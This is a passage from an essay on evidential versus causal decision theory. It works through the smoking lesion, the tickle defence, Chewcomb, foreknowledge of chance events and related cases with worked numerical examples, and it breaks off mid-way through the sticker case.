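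Doctors would also find the 24% figure in both groups if they tossed a coin to decide who smoked, because the lesion would then be equally common among smokers and non-smokers. Under CDT, the lesion affects how worried Ada should be, but its tendency to make people smoke is irrelevant to her decision, and she should smoke because she would enjoy it.

### Noticing the craving

The table doesn't show how the lesion gets people to smoke. Suppose that it works only by making them want to. Everyone with the lesion craves cigarettes, and so do a quarter of the people without it. Of those with the craving, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. These assumptions give the same totals as before, but the 1,000 people now divide differently:

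| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 360 | 162 (45%) | 40 | 18 (45%) |
| No craving | 60 | 6 (10%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |

Ada notices that she craves a cigarette, which raises her probability of cancer from 24% to 45%. Smoking would be no further evidence of cancer, since 45% of people with the craving get it whether they smoke or not. Her evidential sums are now −44 for smoking and −45 for abstaining, so EDT recommends smoking by the same margin as CDT.

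This is the tickle defence of EDT. The name comes from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the box. Once she has felt it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. In Ada's case, the lesion influences her choice only through the craving. She knows she has the craving, so her choice is no further evidence about the lesion. Smoking is related to cancer only through the lesion, so her choice is no further evidence about cancer either. So only the pleasure of smoking matters to her decision. She doesn't need to find out whether she has the lesion, which only half of the people with the craving have.

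The defence fails if the lesion also acts in some way that Ada can't notice. Suppose it makes the craving harder to resist, so that 180 of the 200 people with the lesion still smoke, but only 150 of the 200 people who have the craving without the lesion do. (If 90 people without the craving smoke, the totals remain the same.) Among people with the craving, 48% of smokers then get cancer, compared with 30% of non-smokers. Abstaining again does better under EDT, with an expected value of −30 compared with about −47 for smoking. Ada might be able to correct for this if people with the lesion had noticeably stronger cravings. But if the lesion directly made her hand reach for the packet, she would notice nothing until she had done it.

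### Eells's general argument

Ellery Eells argued in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality* that rational agents always have something like a tickle to use as evidence. His main assumption, quoted in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), is that a common cause can lead a rational person to perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. A full description of her beliefs and desires is called a metatickle.

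In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) states the argument in terms of probability. Let T be the metatickle, C the common cause, A the act, and S the state of the world that the agent cares about, such as having cancer.

1. P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C). Given her beliefs and desires, the common cause makes no further difference to what she does.
2. P(A | C) = P(A | not C). This follows if she is certain of T.
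3. P(C | A) = P(C | not A). If C is no evidence about A, then A is no evidence about C.
4. P(S | A and T) = P(S | T). Her act is no evidence about the state of the world.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's knowledge of her own mind removes the correlation between her choice and the contents of the opaque box. EDT and CDT then agree, and Eells concluded that she should take both boxes.

The last step also assumes that C accounts for the whole correlation between the act and S. Otherwise the act could be evidence about S even if it is no evidence about C. Eells therefore assumed in 1982 that the common cause forms a conjunctive fork with its effects, meaning that it satisfies Reichenbach's conditions and screens the effects off from each other. Not every common cause does this. For example, if two billiard balls collide and fly apart at an unpredictable angle, knowing one ball's direction helps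 you predict the other's even if you already know about the collision.

Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend EDT without assuming a conjunctive fork. They say that their assumptions are about rational deliberation, not the nature of causality. This makes the defence more general, since the agent no longer has to believe that correlations always arise from such a fork. But she must still believe that whatever produces the correlation can affect her choice only through her reasons.

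If the defence works, cases like the smoking lesion only seem to be counterexamples to EDT. It would also support the claim in Horwich's *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985) that intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle the dispute, because the two theories agree about those decisions. Horwich preferred EDT for other reasons, including its relative simplicity.

### Slips between choosing and acting

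People don't always do what they have chosen. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, uses this against the defence, with an example from Bas van Fraassen about twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each twin knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly, so she learns nothing new about her sister from her own choice. But each may slip and do the opposite of what she chose, and their slips are correlated.

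Suppose both twins choose to defect, but one time in a hundred both slip and cooperate. They never slip separately. If one twin finds herself cooperating, she can be sure her sister is too. On the payoffs used earlier, cooperating has an evidential value of 2 and defecting 1, so EDT recommends cooperation. More self-knowledge wouldn't change this, because the slips don't come from the twins' beliefs or desires.

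Eells and Sober had anticipated this kind of case. They assume that the agent regards the direction of any slip as random with respect to the outcome. If she thought her act would be made to fit the outcome however she deliberated, she would have no reason to apply a theory of rational choice. They accept that CDT does better when slips are correlated, but only to the extent that the situation is not a proper decision. Armendt is not persuaded, and the example supports him, because the twins do what they chose 99 times out of 100, which is surely enough for them to want advice about what to choose.

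### Do agents know what they want?

The defence also assumes that agents know their own minds, which Armendt doubts is a requirement of practical rationality. People eat out of boredom and think they are hungry, or turn down a job out of fear and think they never wanted it. If Ada can't tell whether what she feels is a craving, she has only the original figures of 40% and 12.4% to go on, and according to EDT she should abstain. A defender of EDT could answer that her real fault is a lack of self-knowledge. But people with imperfect self-knowledge still have to make decisions, and *Egan and Agents* follows Lewis in holding that decision theory should cover agents who learn nothing about their condition until they act.

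Another difficulty is that deliberation changes the beliefs that an agent is supposed to know. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process in which the agent, at each moment, leans further towards whichever option has the higher evidential value. As she becomes more certain of what she will do, she learns less from her choice, and the gap between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing shrinks to zero.

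For example, let x be the player's probability that she will take both boxes, and let the gap be 3.92 × x × (1 − x). The gap is 0.98 when she is undecided (x = 0.5) and 0 when she is certain either way. EDT favours one box while the gap is greater than 0.001. An undecided player therefore becomes more confident that she will take one box until x falls to about 0.00026, where the gap is 0.001 and the options are equally good. She stops there, almost certain of taking one box, because taking both would look better if x fell any further. She reaches Eells's conclusion only if she started out nearly certain that she would take both boxes.

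Huttegger replies that a player has no reason to stop thinking just because the options are tied. Her choice is still evidence about the box, so she has more to learn about her own inclinations. In his model the gap keeps closing and, once closed, stays closed. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, and every such deliberation ends in two-boxing. The model shows that EDT can consistently lead to two-boxing, but it assumes that deliberation closes the gap and doesn't show that real deliberation would. Huttegger also accepts that EDT and CDT can still conflict when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions.

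The repair works less well for Death in Damascus. Khan gives survival a value of 10 and subtracts 1 for the ride to Aleppo. Suppose the traveller has thought until her choice is no longer evidence about where Death is. If she then puts the probability that Death is in Aleppo above 0.45, she should stay in Damascus, and if she puts it below 0.45, she should ride. Her decision depends on the probability she happened to settle on, which makes no difference in Newcomb's problem.

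### Price's chocolate eater

Price, in *Agency and probabilistic causality*, gives a defense of EDT that requires less self-knowledge from the agent. In his example, which *Egan and Agents* quotes, doctors discover that a bodily state makes people eat chocolate and later causes a migraine. The chocolate itself does not cause the migraine. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Should he give up chocolate?

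The essay gives a migraine a value of −100 and the chocolate a value of 1. It sets the probability that Coco is in the pre-migraine state at 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he doesn't, and assumes that the state always leads to a migraine. The evidential values are −89 for eating and −20 for declining, so declining seems to be the better choice under EDT.

Price replies that the figure of 0.2 doesn't apply to Coco. Most people who turn down chocolate do so because they don't fancy any, which is a sign that they aren't in the pre-migraine state. Coco does fancy some, and if he turns it down, it will be because he has been reading about the correlation, so his refusal would not be a sign of good health. Likewise, in the smoking example, 540 of the 580 non-smokers never had the craving, so their low rate of cancer tells you very little about someone who craves a cigarette and abstains in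 the hope of good news.

Nobody has statistics on people who decline chocolate for Coco's reason, and Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation when deciding and enjoy the chocolate. Price also denies that Coco could use such statistics in deciding, even if they showed that the correlation held among people who had thought about it just as Coco has, because Coco has to regard his choice as depending on his own beliefs and desires. In a later commentary, Price recalls that he and Peter Menzies argued in 1993 that an agent's probabilities may differ from those of someone watching her. Price's denial is harder to accept than his point about the missing statistics. If every careful reasoner so far had fitted the correlation, Coco would need some reason to think himself an exception, and feeling that he chooses freely wouldn't give him one, since the others presumably felt that too.

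*Egan and Agents* objects that Price's argument undermines only one of the two figures. If Coco eats the chocolate because it appeals to him, that may well be a sign of the pre-migraine state, so 0.9 could still be right. But he doesn't know the probability given that he declines in order to avoid bad news. The essay suggests that he use the same probability for both options. If he uses the average of the two figures, 0.55, eating is worth −54 and declining −55. Eating would be ahead by 1 whatever shared probability he used.

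The essay also tests Price's view on a case by Andy Egan in which a man, Paul, can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If he ignores that correlation when deciding, as Coco did, he may press the button and be killed. Unlike Coco's chocolate, the button would itself cause the harm, so anyone who argues for ignoring correlations needs to distinguish the two cases.

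### Spohn's case for one-boxing

So far the common cause has been something that happened to the agent, such as a lesion. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, suggests that it could be her own decision, and argues that CDT itself recommends one box. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to find it "self-pitying" for rational people to complain that the game rewards irrationality.

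The usual causal models include nothing that causes the act. Spohn adds the "decision situation", the agent's beliefs and desires as they come together in an intention. He calls a model that includes it "reflexive", because the agent is thinking about the causes of her own acts. In both Eells's picture and Spohn's, the decision situation causes the act. Eells adds a hidden factor that influences both the decision situation and the prediction, while Spohn has no hidden factor and takes the decision situation to cause the prediction too.

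Suppose the predictor detects her decision with 99% accuracy. Deciding on one box is then worth $990,000, and deciding on both is worth $11,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same figures in the standard problem, but here her decision affects the prediction, so a causal decision theorist can use the 99% too.

Spohn compares three stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, you shouldn't smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, you should smoke if you want to. In the third story, the desire causes cancer directly, not through smoking. You would then be better off without the desire, so a rational person wouldn't have it and therefore wouldn't smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the third story.

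Spohn finds his argument more convincing for the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan checks your intention, and you keep the money whether you drink or not. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you can foresee that tonight, it seems you can't form the intention. Spohn replies that if you truly decide before midnight, your decision leads to both the payment and the drinking. For him, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. You decide to drink because $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, and the next day you do.

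If you leave the decision out of such a model, the act appears to influence the earlier scan or prediction. Spohn says that this apparent influence is only a trace of the common cause and that nothing is affecting the past. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (Spohn 2003) presents an earlier version of the argument that also covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the dependency equilibria it introduces.

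The obvious objection is that the scientist asks for an early decision, while the player in Newcomb's problem usually makes up her mind in front of the boxes, after the prediction has been made. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when she deliberates. He says people can have commitments they have never thought about, just as they have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this answer may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem.

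Spohn's model has a serious weakness. It doesn't describe a player who is still undecided in front of the boxes, because she has no early decision for the predictor to detect. A player who finds that she is committed to one box can still ask whether to go through with it, and taking both boxes would now gain her $1,000. Spohn rules this out by counting her as decided only if she won't reconsider. That is a good reason to become someone who doesn't reconsider, as causal decision theorists already accept, but it gives them no reason to think one-boxing is the better act once the box has been filled or left empty.

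The argument also depends on what the predictor detects. If he relies on an outward sign that the decision doesn't influence, as in cases William MacAskill has described, then deciding to take one box doesn't affect whether it is filled. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but it adds non-causal knowledge to a causal model instead of using Spohn's reflexive graphs.

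### The same figures without a lesion

Now suppose Ada learns that there is no lesion. Smoking is still harmless, and 40% of smokers and 12.4% of non-smokers still get cancer, but no earlier factor explains the difference. CDT still recommends smoking, because it never treated the correlation as an influence. By its calculation, Ada's probability of cancer is 24% whether or not she smokes.

Under EDT, Ada no longer has a reason to smoke. Noticing her craving helped only because the lesion influenced her choice solely through that craving. If nothing causes both smoking and cancer, she may know her own beliefs and desires perfectly and still find that smokers who share them get cancer more often than non-smokers who do. EDT then recommends abstaining, unless some other fact removes the correlation, as the date did for the baker. The two theories can therefore disagree more without a common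 cause than with one, provided Ada has good reason to believe in a correlation that nothing explains.

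## What if you know in advance how a chance event will match your bet?

It is hard to see how Ada could come to believe in a correlation that nothing explains, because a long run of correlated cases would normally be evidence of a hidden cause. Philosophers avoid this problem by supposing that someone who can see the future tells the agent about it. She can then know that a coincidence is coming and that it is only a coincidence. Their simplest examples use a fair coin, which has no connection with anyone's choices but can still match them by luck.

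### Lewis's rule for belief and chance

The chance of an event is its objective probability, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A fair coin has a chance of 0.5 of landing heads even if everyone watching feels sure of tails. In 1980 David Lewis proposed a rule linking chances to degrees of belief. He called it the Principal Principle, because he thought it captured all we know about chance:

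P₀(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

P₀ stands for the probabilities a reasonable person would have before she had any evidence. A is an event, x is its chance at the time in question, and E is anything else she knows that is admissible. Evidence is admissible if it bears on whether A will happen only by bearing on A's chance. If you know that a coin is fair, its last ten results are admissible, so your probability for heads on the next toss should still be 0.5.

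*Chance as a Guide to Life* illustrates the distinction between admissible and inadmissible evidence with the weather. If you want to know whether it will rain tomorrow, the fact that it has rained for three days is admissible, but the fact that everyone will be carrying an umbrella tomorrow is not, because it reveals the outcome.

Lewis meant that inadmissible evidence overrides the chances, not that you should ignore it. Suppose you somehow know that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses. Lewis thought it would be an "obvious blunder" to give heads a probability of 0.5 on one of those tosses. You should give it 0.99, although its chance is still 0.5.

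### The Chewcomb problem

Price turned this exception into a decision problem, which he called the chancy Newcomb problem, or "Chewcomb". God offers you a free bet on a fair coin:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Going by the coin's chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Then Satan, who has a crystal ball and is telling the truth, says the coin will land tails about 99% of the time when you bet on the toss and about half the time when you don't. With these probabilities, a bet on heads is worth $100 × 0.01, or $1, and a bet on tails is worth $50 × 0.99, or $49.50.

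The coin is still fair. A fair coin can land tails at least 99 times in 100 tosses, with a probability of about one in 10²⁸. As Price remarks, the world is full of unlikely conjunctions, and the only odd thing about this one is that somebody knows about it beforehand.

If you have to bet one way or the other, EDT and CDT both recommend tails. Your bet doesn't influence the coin, but you now assign a probability of 0.99 to tails, and CDT uses that probability for both options. Tails is the better bet whenever its probability is above 2/3, so the tip reverses your choice. An accidental match can therefore affect which bet CDT recommends if you know about it in advance.

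Price imagines a "Mad-Dog Objectivist" who bets on heads anyway, reasoning that a fair coin is as likely to land heads as tails and that heads pays more. Over 100 bets, this Objectivist would win about $100, while someone who took the tip would win about $4,950. He could still say, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that the riches had gone to the irrational. Price doesn't know of anyone who holds this view about chance.

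### Price's three-way dilemma for Lewis

Now suppose you may also decline to bet, in which case you get nothing. Nobody has a reason to turn down a bet that can't lose money, so the extra option shouldn't affect which side you bet on. But Price thinks this option creates a problem for Lewis, because the tip now gives only the probability of tails if you bet, but Lewis's formula for CDT needs the unconditional probability of tails. The only candidate Price sees is the coin's chance of 0.5, which would make heads the better bet.

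Lewis then has three possible answers, and Price finds a fault in each:

| If you must bet | If you may decline | The problem for Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | He ignores inadmissible evidence, which he called a blunder |
| Tails | Heads | An option that nobody wants reverses his advice |
| Tails | Tails | He departs from his own version of CDT |

Lewis's treatment of chance events makes the last row look less clear-cut. When the world is chancy, his hypotheses about what depends on what specify only the chances. Here the only such hypothesis is that the coin is fair whatever you do. The value of betting on tails is then its expected value given that you bet on tails and the coin is fair. If you use the 0.99 from the tip in that calculation, betting on tails comes out ahead. But Price points out that the tip then affects the result through what your decision to bet indicates about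 the coin, and Lewis designed his theory to exclude what he called the "news-bearing aspect" of an option.

Lewis knew that his theory had trouble with foreknowledge of chance events. In 1981 he wrote that he had no firm views about such cases, which he thought "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". In a 1982 letter to Wlodek Rabinowicz, he suggested that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might break down in these cases. Price objects that one can't defend a theory by declining to apply it to hard cases, especially when Newcomb's problem is itself so extraordinary.

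But the dilemma rests on a doubtful step. If b is your probability that you will bet, your unconditional probability of tails is 0.99 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b). This equals 0.5 only if you are certain that you won't bet. The causal values are:

U(bet on heads) = 50 − 49b

U(bet on tails) = 25 + 24.5b

Tails is better whenever b is above 0.34. Since declining wins nothing and both bets are free, you should be almost certain that you will bet, and CDT then recommends tails in both versions of the game. Price could reply, as he argues elsewhere in the paper, that an agent who is still deliberating has no probability for her own act. But then she has no unconditional probability of tails either, and it is unclear why she should use 0.5. So Lewis can recommend tails both times without giving up CDT.

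### Newcomb's problem with a coin

Price also describes a version with boxes, "Boxy Chewcomb", in which the two theories conflict outright. You may take an opaque box, or that box plus $1,000. The opaque box, which you will collect tomorrow, will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails in 99% of future games in which people take one box, and heads in 99% of those in which they take both.

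The expected values EDT uses are the same as with a 99% predictor, so it recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice doesn't affect how the coin lands.

This game has no predictor and no common cause. The coin has a 0.5 chance of landing tails whoever is playing, so no earlier fact about the players makes tails more likely for those who take one box. The match is accidental, but it gives a follower of EDT as strong a reason to take one box as the best brain scan would, because EDT requires only the probabilities, and she has them from a source she trusts.

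Causal decision theorists can accept the tip about the ordinary bets and still take both boxes here. Someone who bets on tails and wins $50 would have won nothing by betting on heads. But someone who takes one box and finds $1,000,000 would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both, provided the coin would have landed the same way. Price mentions this defence and tries to rebut it by denying that the coin would have landed the same way.

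### Hall's reply: the chances are different

In papers published in 1994 and 2004, Ned Hall argued that Lewis's exception is unnecessary. Hall compares chance to an expert whose opinions you should adopt. The expert he has in mind is good at judging how one piece of information bears on another, rather than one who knows a great deal. On his view, your confidence in an event should therefore match its chance given all your evidence, including anything you learned from a crystal ball. If the chance of tails given Satan's tip is 0.99, you can follow the chances and bet on tails.

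Hall and Lewis therefore agree about what to believe and how to bet, but they describe the case differently. Lewis says that your beliefs should depart from the chances, while Hall says that the chances themselves are strange. *Chance as a Guide to Life* leans towards Hall's description, on the grounds that if anyone really had direct access to the future, we would have to accept that present chances are sensitive to future facts. Gallow prefers Lewis's description, on which the chance of tails remains 50% and you should be more confident of tails than that.

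Price notices that making chances conditional on evidence isn't enough by itself. Someone could insist that a whisper from Satan makes no difference to how a fair coin is likely to land, so even the conditional chance is 0.5. Hall avoids this by making it part of the meaning of "chance" that it can't disagree with a reasonable person's beliefs given all her evidence.

This reply settles the ordinary bets, but it is awkward for a two-boxer. In Boxy Chewcomb, the chance of tails would now be 0.99 given that you take one box and 0.01 given that you take both. Taking one box would seem to raise the chance of a million dollars, and people usually count raising the chance of something as influencing it. CDT would then recommend one box too. So a causal decision theorist who wants to take both boxes should agree with Lewis that the coin stays fair.

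### A bet you know you will lose

Gallow defends CDT without changing the chances. In his case "foreknown loss", a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads, so you gain $100 or lose $50. An oracle tells you the coin will land tails, and this time the news doesn't depend on whether you bet. Obviously you shouldn't bet, but whether CDT implies this depends on its account of what would happen if you did.

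One answer is to use the chances. Betting would then bring you $100 or −$50 with equal chances:

U(bet) = 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25

Declining has a value of zero, so under CDT you should make a bet that you know you will lose. The oracle's news doesn't change the calculation, because the chances are the same with or without it.

The theory improves if it adopts strong centering, the condition that if you do bet, what would happen if you bet is what actually happens. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz (2009) develops a version of CDT along these lines, which he first suggested in his correspondence with Lewis. It uses "centered chances", which depend on events after the choice as well as before it. If an act turns out badly because of a very unlikely event, the centered chance of that event given the act is 1, because the event occurred.

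Let b again be the probability that you bet. If you do bet, the coin lands tails and you lose $50. If you don't, the theory goes back to the ordinary chances and counts the bet you didn't make as worth $25. The expected value of betting is therefore:

U(bet) = −50 × b + 25 × (1 − b) = 25 − 75b

Betting now looks bad if b is above 1/3 and good if it is below. As you become more confident that you will decline, CDT starts to favour betting. Gallow rejects this too, because someone who declines still knows that the coin will land tails and that she would have lost.

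His solution is to hold fixed everything that your choice doesn't influence, including the results of later chance events. He supports it with an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose you turn down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems clear that you would have won if you had taken the bet, even though you had only a 50% chance of winning when you turned it down. People who say this hold the coin's result fixed while imagining a different choice.

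In the foreknown loss case, the coin lands tails and would have landed tails whatever you did. Betting has a value of −$50 for every b, so CDT recommends declining, as EDT does.

### Bales and the pauper's armour

Adam Bales defended CDT in 2016 with a different case, the pauper's problem. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but armour would cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Should he buy the armour?

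Gallow gives survival a value of 10 and the savings a value of 1. If the pauper goes by the chances, buying the armour is worth 9 and not buying it is worth 2, so he should buy it. If he goes by the evidence that he will survive either way, buying is worth 10 and not buying is worth 11, so he should keep his money. He can't use Gallow's rule to hold his survival fixed, because the armour influences whether he survives.

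Bales argued that such cases don't refute CDT because some versions handle them correctly, and he favoured Rabinowicz's version. As Gallow describes the argument, Bales showed that CDT can give whichever verdict you like if you choose a suitable account of what would happen. That is a good reply to the charge that CDT is committed to a foolish verdict, but a theory that can give any verdict offers the pauper little guidance. Gallow also objects that the versions giving a firm verdict on the armour go wrong in other cases, such as foreknown loss.

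With strong centering, buying is worth 9 + c and not buying is worth 11 − 9c, where c is the pauper's probability that he will buy. So he should buy if c is above 1/5 and keep his money if it is below. Gallow thinks there is something right about this advice. If the pauper buys the armour and lives, it very probably saved him, and if he lives without it, he didn't need it, so either way he can be glad of his choice. But Gallow agrees that CDT is flawed in making its advice depend on what the pauper expects to do.

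### A tip that holds only if you bet

In foreknown loss, the oracle's news is true whether or not you bet, but Satan's tip in Chewcomb concerns only the occasions when you do. To see whether Gallow's repair also covers that kind of tip, we can keep the prizes from foreknown loss but have the oracle tell you that the coin will land tails if you bet. If you don't bet, heads and tails are equally likely.

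Under EDT, betting is worth −$50 and declining is worth nothing, so you should decline. For CDT, the coin's result is still causally independent of your choice, and Gallow's rule still holds it fixed. But you no longer know what the result is, so there are three possibilities:

| What happens | Probability | What betting would bring |
|---|---|---|
| You bet and the coin lands tails | b | −$50 |
| You decline and the coin lands heads | (1 − b)/2 | $100 |
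| You decline and the coin lands tails | (1 − b)/2 | −$50 |

If b is your probability that you will bet, the expected value of betting is −50b + 25 × (1 − b), or 25 − 75b. This is the same formula that Gallow rejected in foreknown loss, even though the coin's result is now held fixed. According to CDT, you should decline if you think you will probably bet, and bet if you are fairly sure you will decline. The two options are equally good only when b is 1/3.

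Gallow can reply, because he accepts similar advice in a case called "choosing the chances". You must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you neither win nor lose money. An oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. With strong centering, the black coin is worth 30 − 120b, where b is now your probability of flipping it, so CDT's advice again depends on what you expect to do.

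Many people would say you should flip the white coin, since you know black would lose. Gallow thinks this confuses what you can know with what you can control. If you flip the white coin, the oracle was talking about the white coin. You have learned nothing about how the black one would have landed, and you passed up a gamble worth $30 on average. He could say the same about the conditional tip. Someone who declines doesn't know she would have lost, because the oracle told her only about bets she makes.

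Suppose you get 300 such offers and accept 100 of them. You lose all 100 bets, which costs you $5,000. When you decline the other 200, the coin lands heads about 100 times and tails about 100 times. Those bets would have won you about $10,000 and lost you about $5,000, for a net gain of about as much as you lost on the bets you made. But you can never collect that money, because the coin lands tails whenever you bet.

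Gallow's repair therefore gives the right answer when the information holds whatever you do, and it also works for the prizes in Price's original game, where both bets are free. It doesn't give a firm answer when the bet can lose money and the information is conditional on betting. Gallow can fairly say that this is the difficulty Death in Damascus already raised for CDT, not a new one created by foreknowledge. Still, someone who knows that every bet she makes will lose can easily avoid losing by not betting, and EDT recommends this whatever she expects to do.

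### Causation from the agent's point of view

Price drew a more radical conclusion. Just as Lewis had explained chance partly by its role in guiding belief, Price proposes to explain causation by its role in guiding choice. On this view, which he calls "EviCausalism", B depends causally on A if an expert who is still deciding whether to do A would give B a different probability given A than she otherwise would.

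In Boxy Chewcomb, the probability of tails is much higher given that you take one box, even from your own point of view. Price concludes that taking one box causes the coin to land tails, in the only sense of "cause" that matters for deciding what to do. In that sense, EDT and CDT both recommend taking one box. He allows people to keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but they must then accept exceptions to CDT, just as Lewis accepted exceptions to his rule about chance.

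Price avoids the absurd conclusion that Ada can rid herself of a lesion by not smoking. He asks what would happen if a random device made the choice. The correlation between smoking and the lesion would disappear, as it did when doctors tossed a coin, so Ada should ignore the correlation and smoke. In Boxy Chewcomb, the correlation between the choice and the coin would remain if Satan's tip also covers players who let a die decide for them, and those who take one box would still get rich.

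The test matters for Newcomb's problem because a predictor who studies people's characters or brains would do badly against players who choose by rolling dice. Price therefore thinks that EDT, properly understood, recommends taking both boxes from any even remotely realistic predictor. He recommends taking one box only if the predictor would foresee even a random choice, as a seer might. For Price, a common cause in the agent's character counts against one-boxing, and the case for one-boxing is strongest when the choice and the prediction have no common cause.

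He still has to explain why an agent should treat her own choice like the roll of a die. He argues that if she knew of an earlier fact correlated with one of her options, she could refute the correlation by choosing the other. So while deliberating, she can't regard her choice as correlated with anything she could find out beforehand. This doesn't fully establish what he needs, because Ada may have no way to find out whether she has the lesion before she decides, just as a player can't see into a sealed box. Choosing at random would break the correlation between her choice and the lesion, but her own deliberation might not.

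### Is this only a change of words?

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, restate the argument with an example that Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for each "Click!", which makes the case a Newcomb problem. Dummett first described the link as "quasi-causation" and ten years later as backwards causation, but he never changed his mind about what the man should do.

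According to Price and Liu, causal decision theorists face a dilemma about how to define causation. If they define it by something other than its use in deciding, for instance by the rule that causes never come after their effects, they must explain why a rational person should always follow that rule, even when people who break it reliably do better. If they define it by what it is rational to do, they can't appeal to it to settle a dispute about what is rational.

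The obvious objection is that this only renames the dispute. If Price calls the link between one-boxing and tails "causal", a two-boxer can find another word for what she meant by "causal" and say that rational people should care about that instead. Price expected this objection. He replies that the choice of words makes no difference to what you should do, and that two-boxers still have to explain why causation in their sense should guide action when following it leaves them poorer.

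Two-boxers can reply by appealing to the view of a well-informed friend, as Gallow and the textbook chapter do. A friend who had seen in the crystal ball how the coin would land would want you to take both boxes either way. Price and Liu would answer that this assumes the coin would land the same way whatever you did, which they dispute.

Gallow also shows that the dispute is about more than words or the nature of choice. In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that the two theories disagree only about whether a choice is a free intervention, unaffected by earlier causes. If choices were free interventions, they would be no evidence about a lesion or a character trait, and the theories would agree in those cases. But Gallow uses a case about a sticker on a Christmas present to argue that the theories would still disagree about agents with foreknowledge. *Correlation, Causation,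 and Choice* makes the related point that even an agent who is certain of the underlying chances may have foreknowledge that makes her free interventions evidence about things they don't affect.

The two sides expect the same results from every game of Boxy Chewcomb that is actually played. They disagree about unplayed games, such as how the coin would have landed if a one-boxer had taken both boxes. Price thinks it would probably have landed heads, while Gallow thinks it would still have landed tails. Records of actual games can't settle this. Price's new definition of causation can't either, because Satan's figures cover only choices that people really make.

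## What if you know that your choice will match a fact already settled?

In Boxy Chewcomb, the coin has not landed when you choose. An oracle could also tell you that your choice will match a fact already settled, such as which of two wrapped gifts contains a toy. On the ordinary view of causes, nothing you do now can change where the toy is. Yet once you have heard the oracle, your choice is excellent evidence about where it is, even though nothing earlier influenced both your choice and the toy's location.

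### Two coins that match

Anna tosses a fair coin in one room and Ben tosses another next door. The four possible results are equally likely, so knowing how Anna's coin landed doesn't help you guess how Ben's did. Then Carla, who has seen both coins, tells you that they match. Now there are only two possibilities: either both coins landed heads or both landed tails. If you then learn that Anna's coin landed heads, you can be sure that Ben's did too.

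Neither coin affected the other, and they have no common cause. They were independent for you until you learned that they match from Carla's report, which is a joint effect of both coins. Learning about a common cause can instead remove a correlation, as learning about the food did for the two actors' illnesses. People who study causal models call a joint effect a collider, because two causal arrows meet there.

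The match need not be perfect. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021) gives the example of Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers and falls ill the next day. Suppose each restaurant has a 10% chance of serving bad food, bad food always makes her ill, and nothing else does. The probability that her dinner was bad is then about 53%. If she phones the lunch restaurant and learns that its food was fine, the probability rises to 100%. If she learns that lunch was bad, it falls back to 10%, because lunch already explains her illness.

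Such a correlation holds only among the cases that fit the news. Over many pairs of tosses, Anna's and Ben's coins match about half the time, and you learn from Carla's report only that this pair is one of the matches.

### The sticker

Santa has left two Christmas gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a popular toy and the other a lump of coal, but you don't know which. You are about to put a sticker on one of the gifts, which won't affect who opens it. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy. Gallow, who discusses this case, learned of decisions with this structure from an unpublished paper by John Roberts.

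Santa's packing and your choice both influence a later fact, whether the gift with the sticker is the one with the toy. That fact influences what the oracle says, because she reports what she sees. Her words may then influence you, or you may ignore them. The sticker doesn't change what is in the gifts. The oracle therefore has the same role as Carla, except that you decide how one of the coins lands.

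Let the toy be worth 1 to you and the coal 0, and suppose you trust the oracle completely. The evidential values are:

V(sticker on your gift) = 1

V(sticker on your sister's gift) = 0

EDT recommends putting the sticker on your own gift. Under CDT, the probability that the toy is yours is the same for both options. Because the toy goes with the sticker, this probability equals y, your probability that you will mark your own gift:

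U(sticker on your gift) = y

U(sticker on your sister's gift) = y

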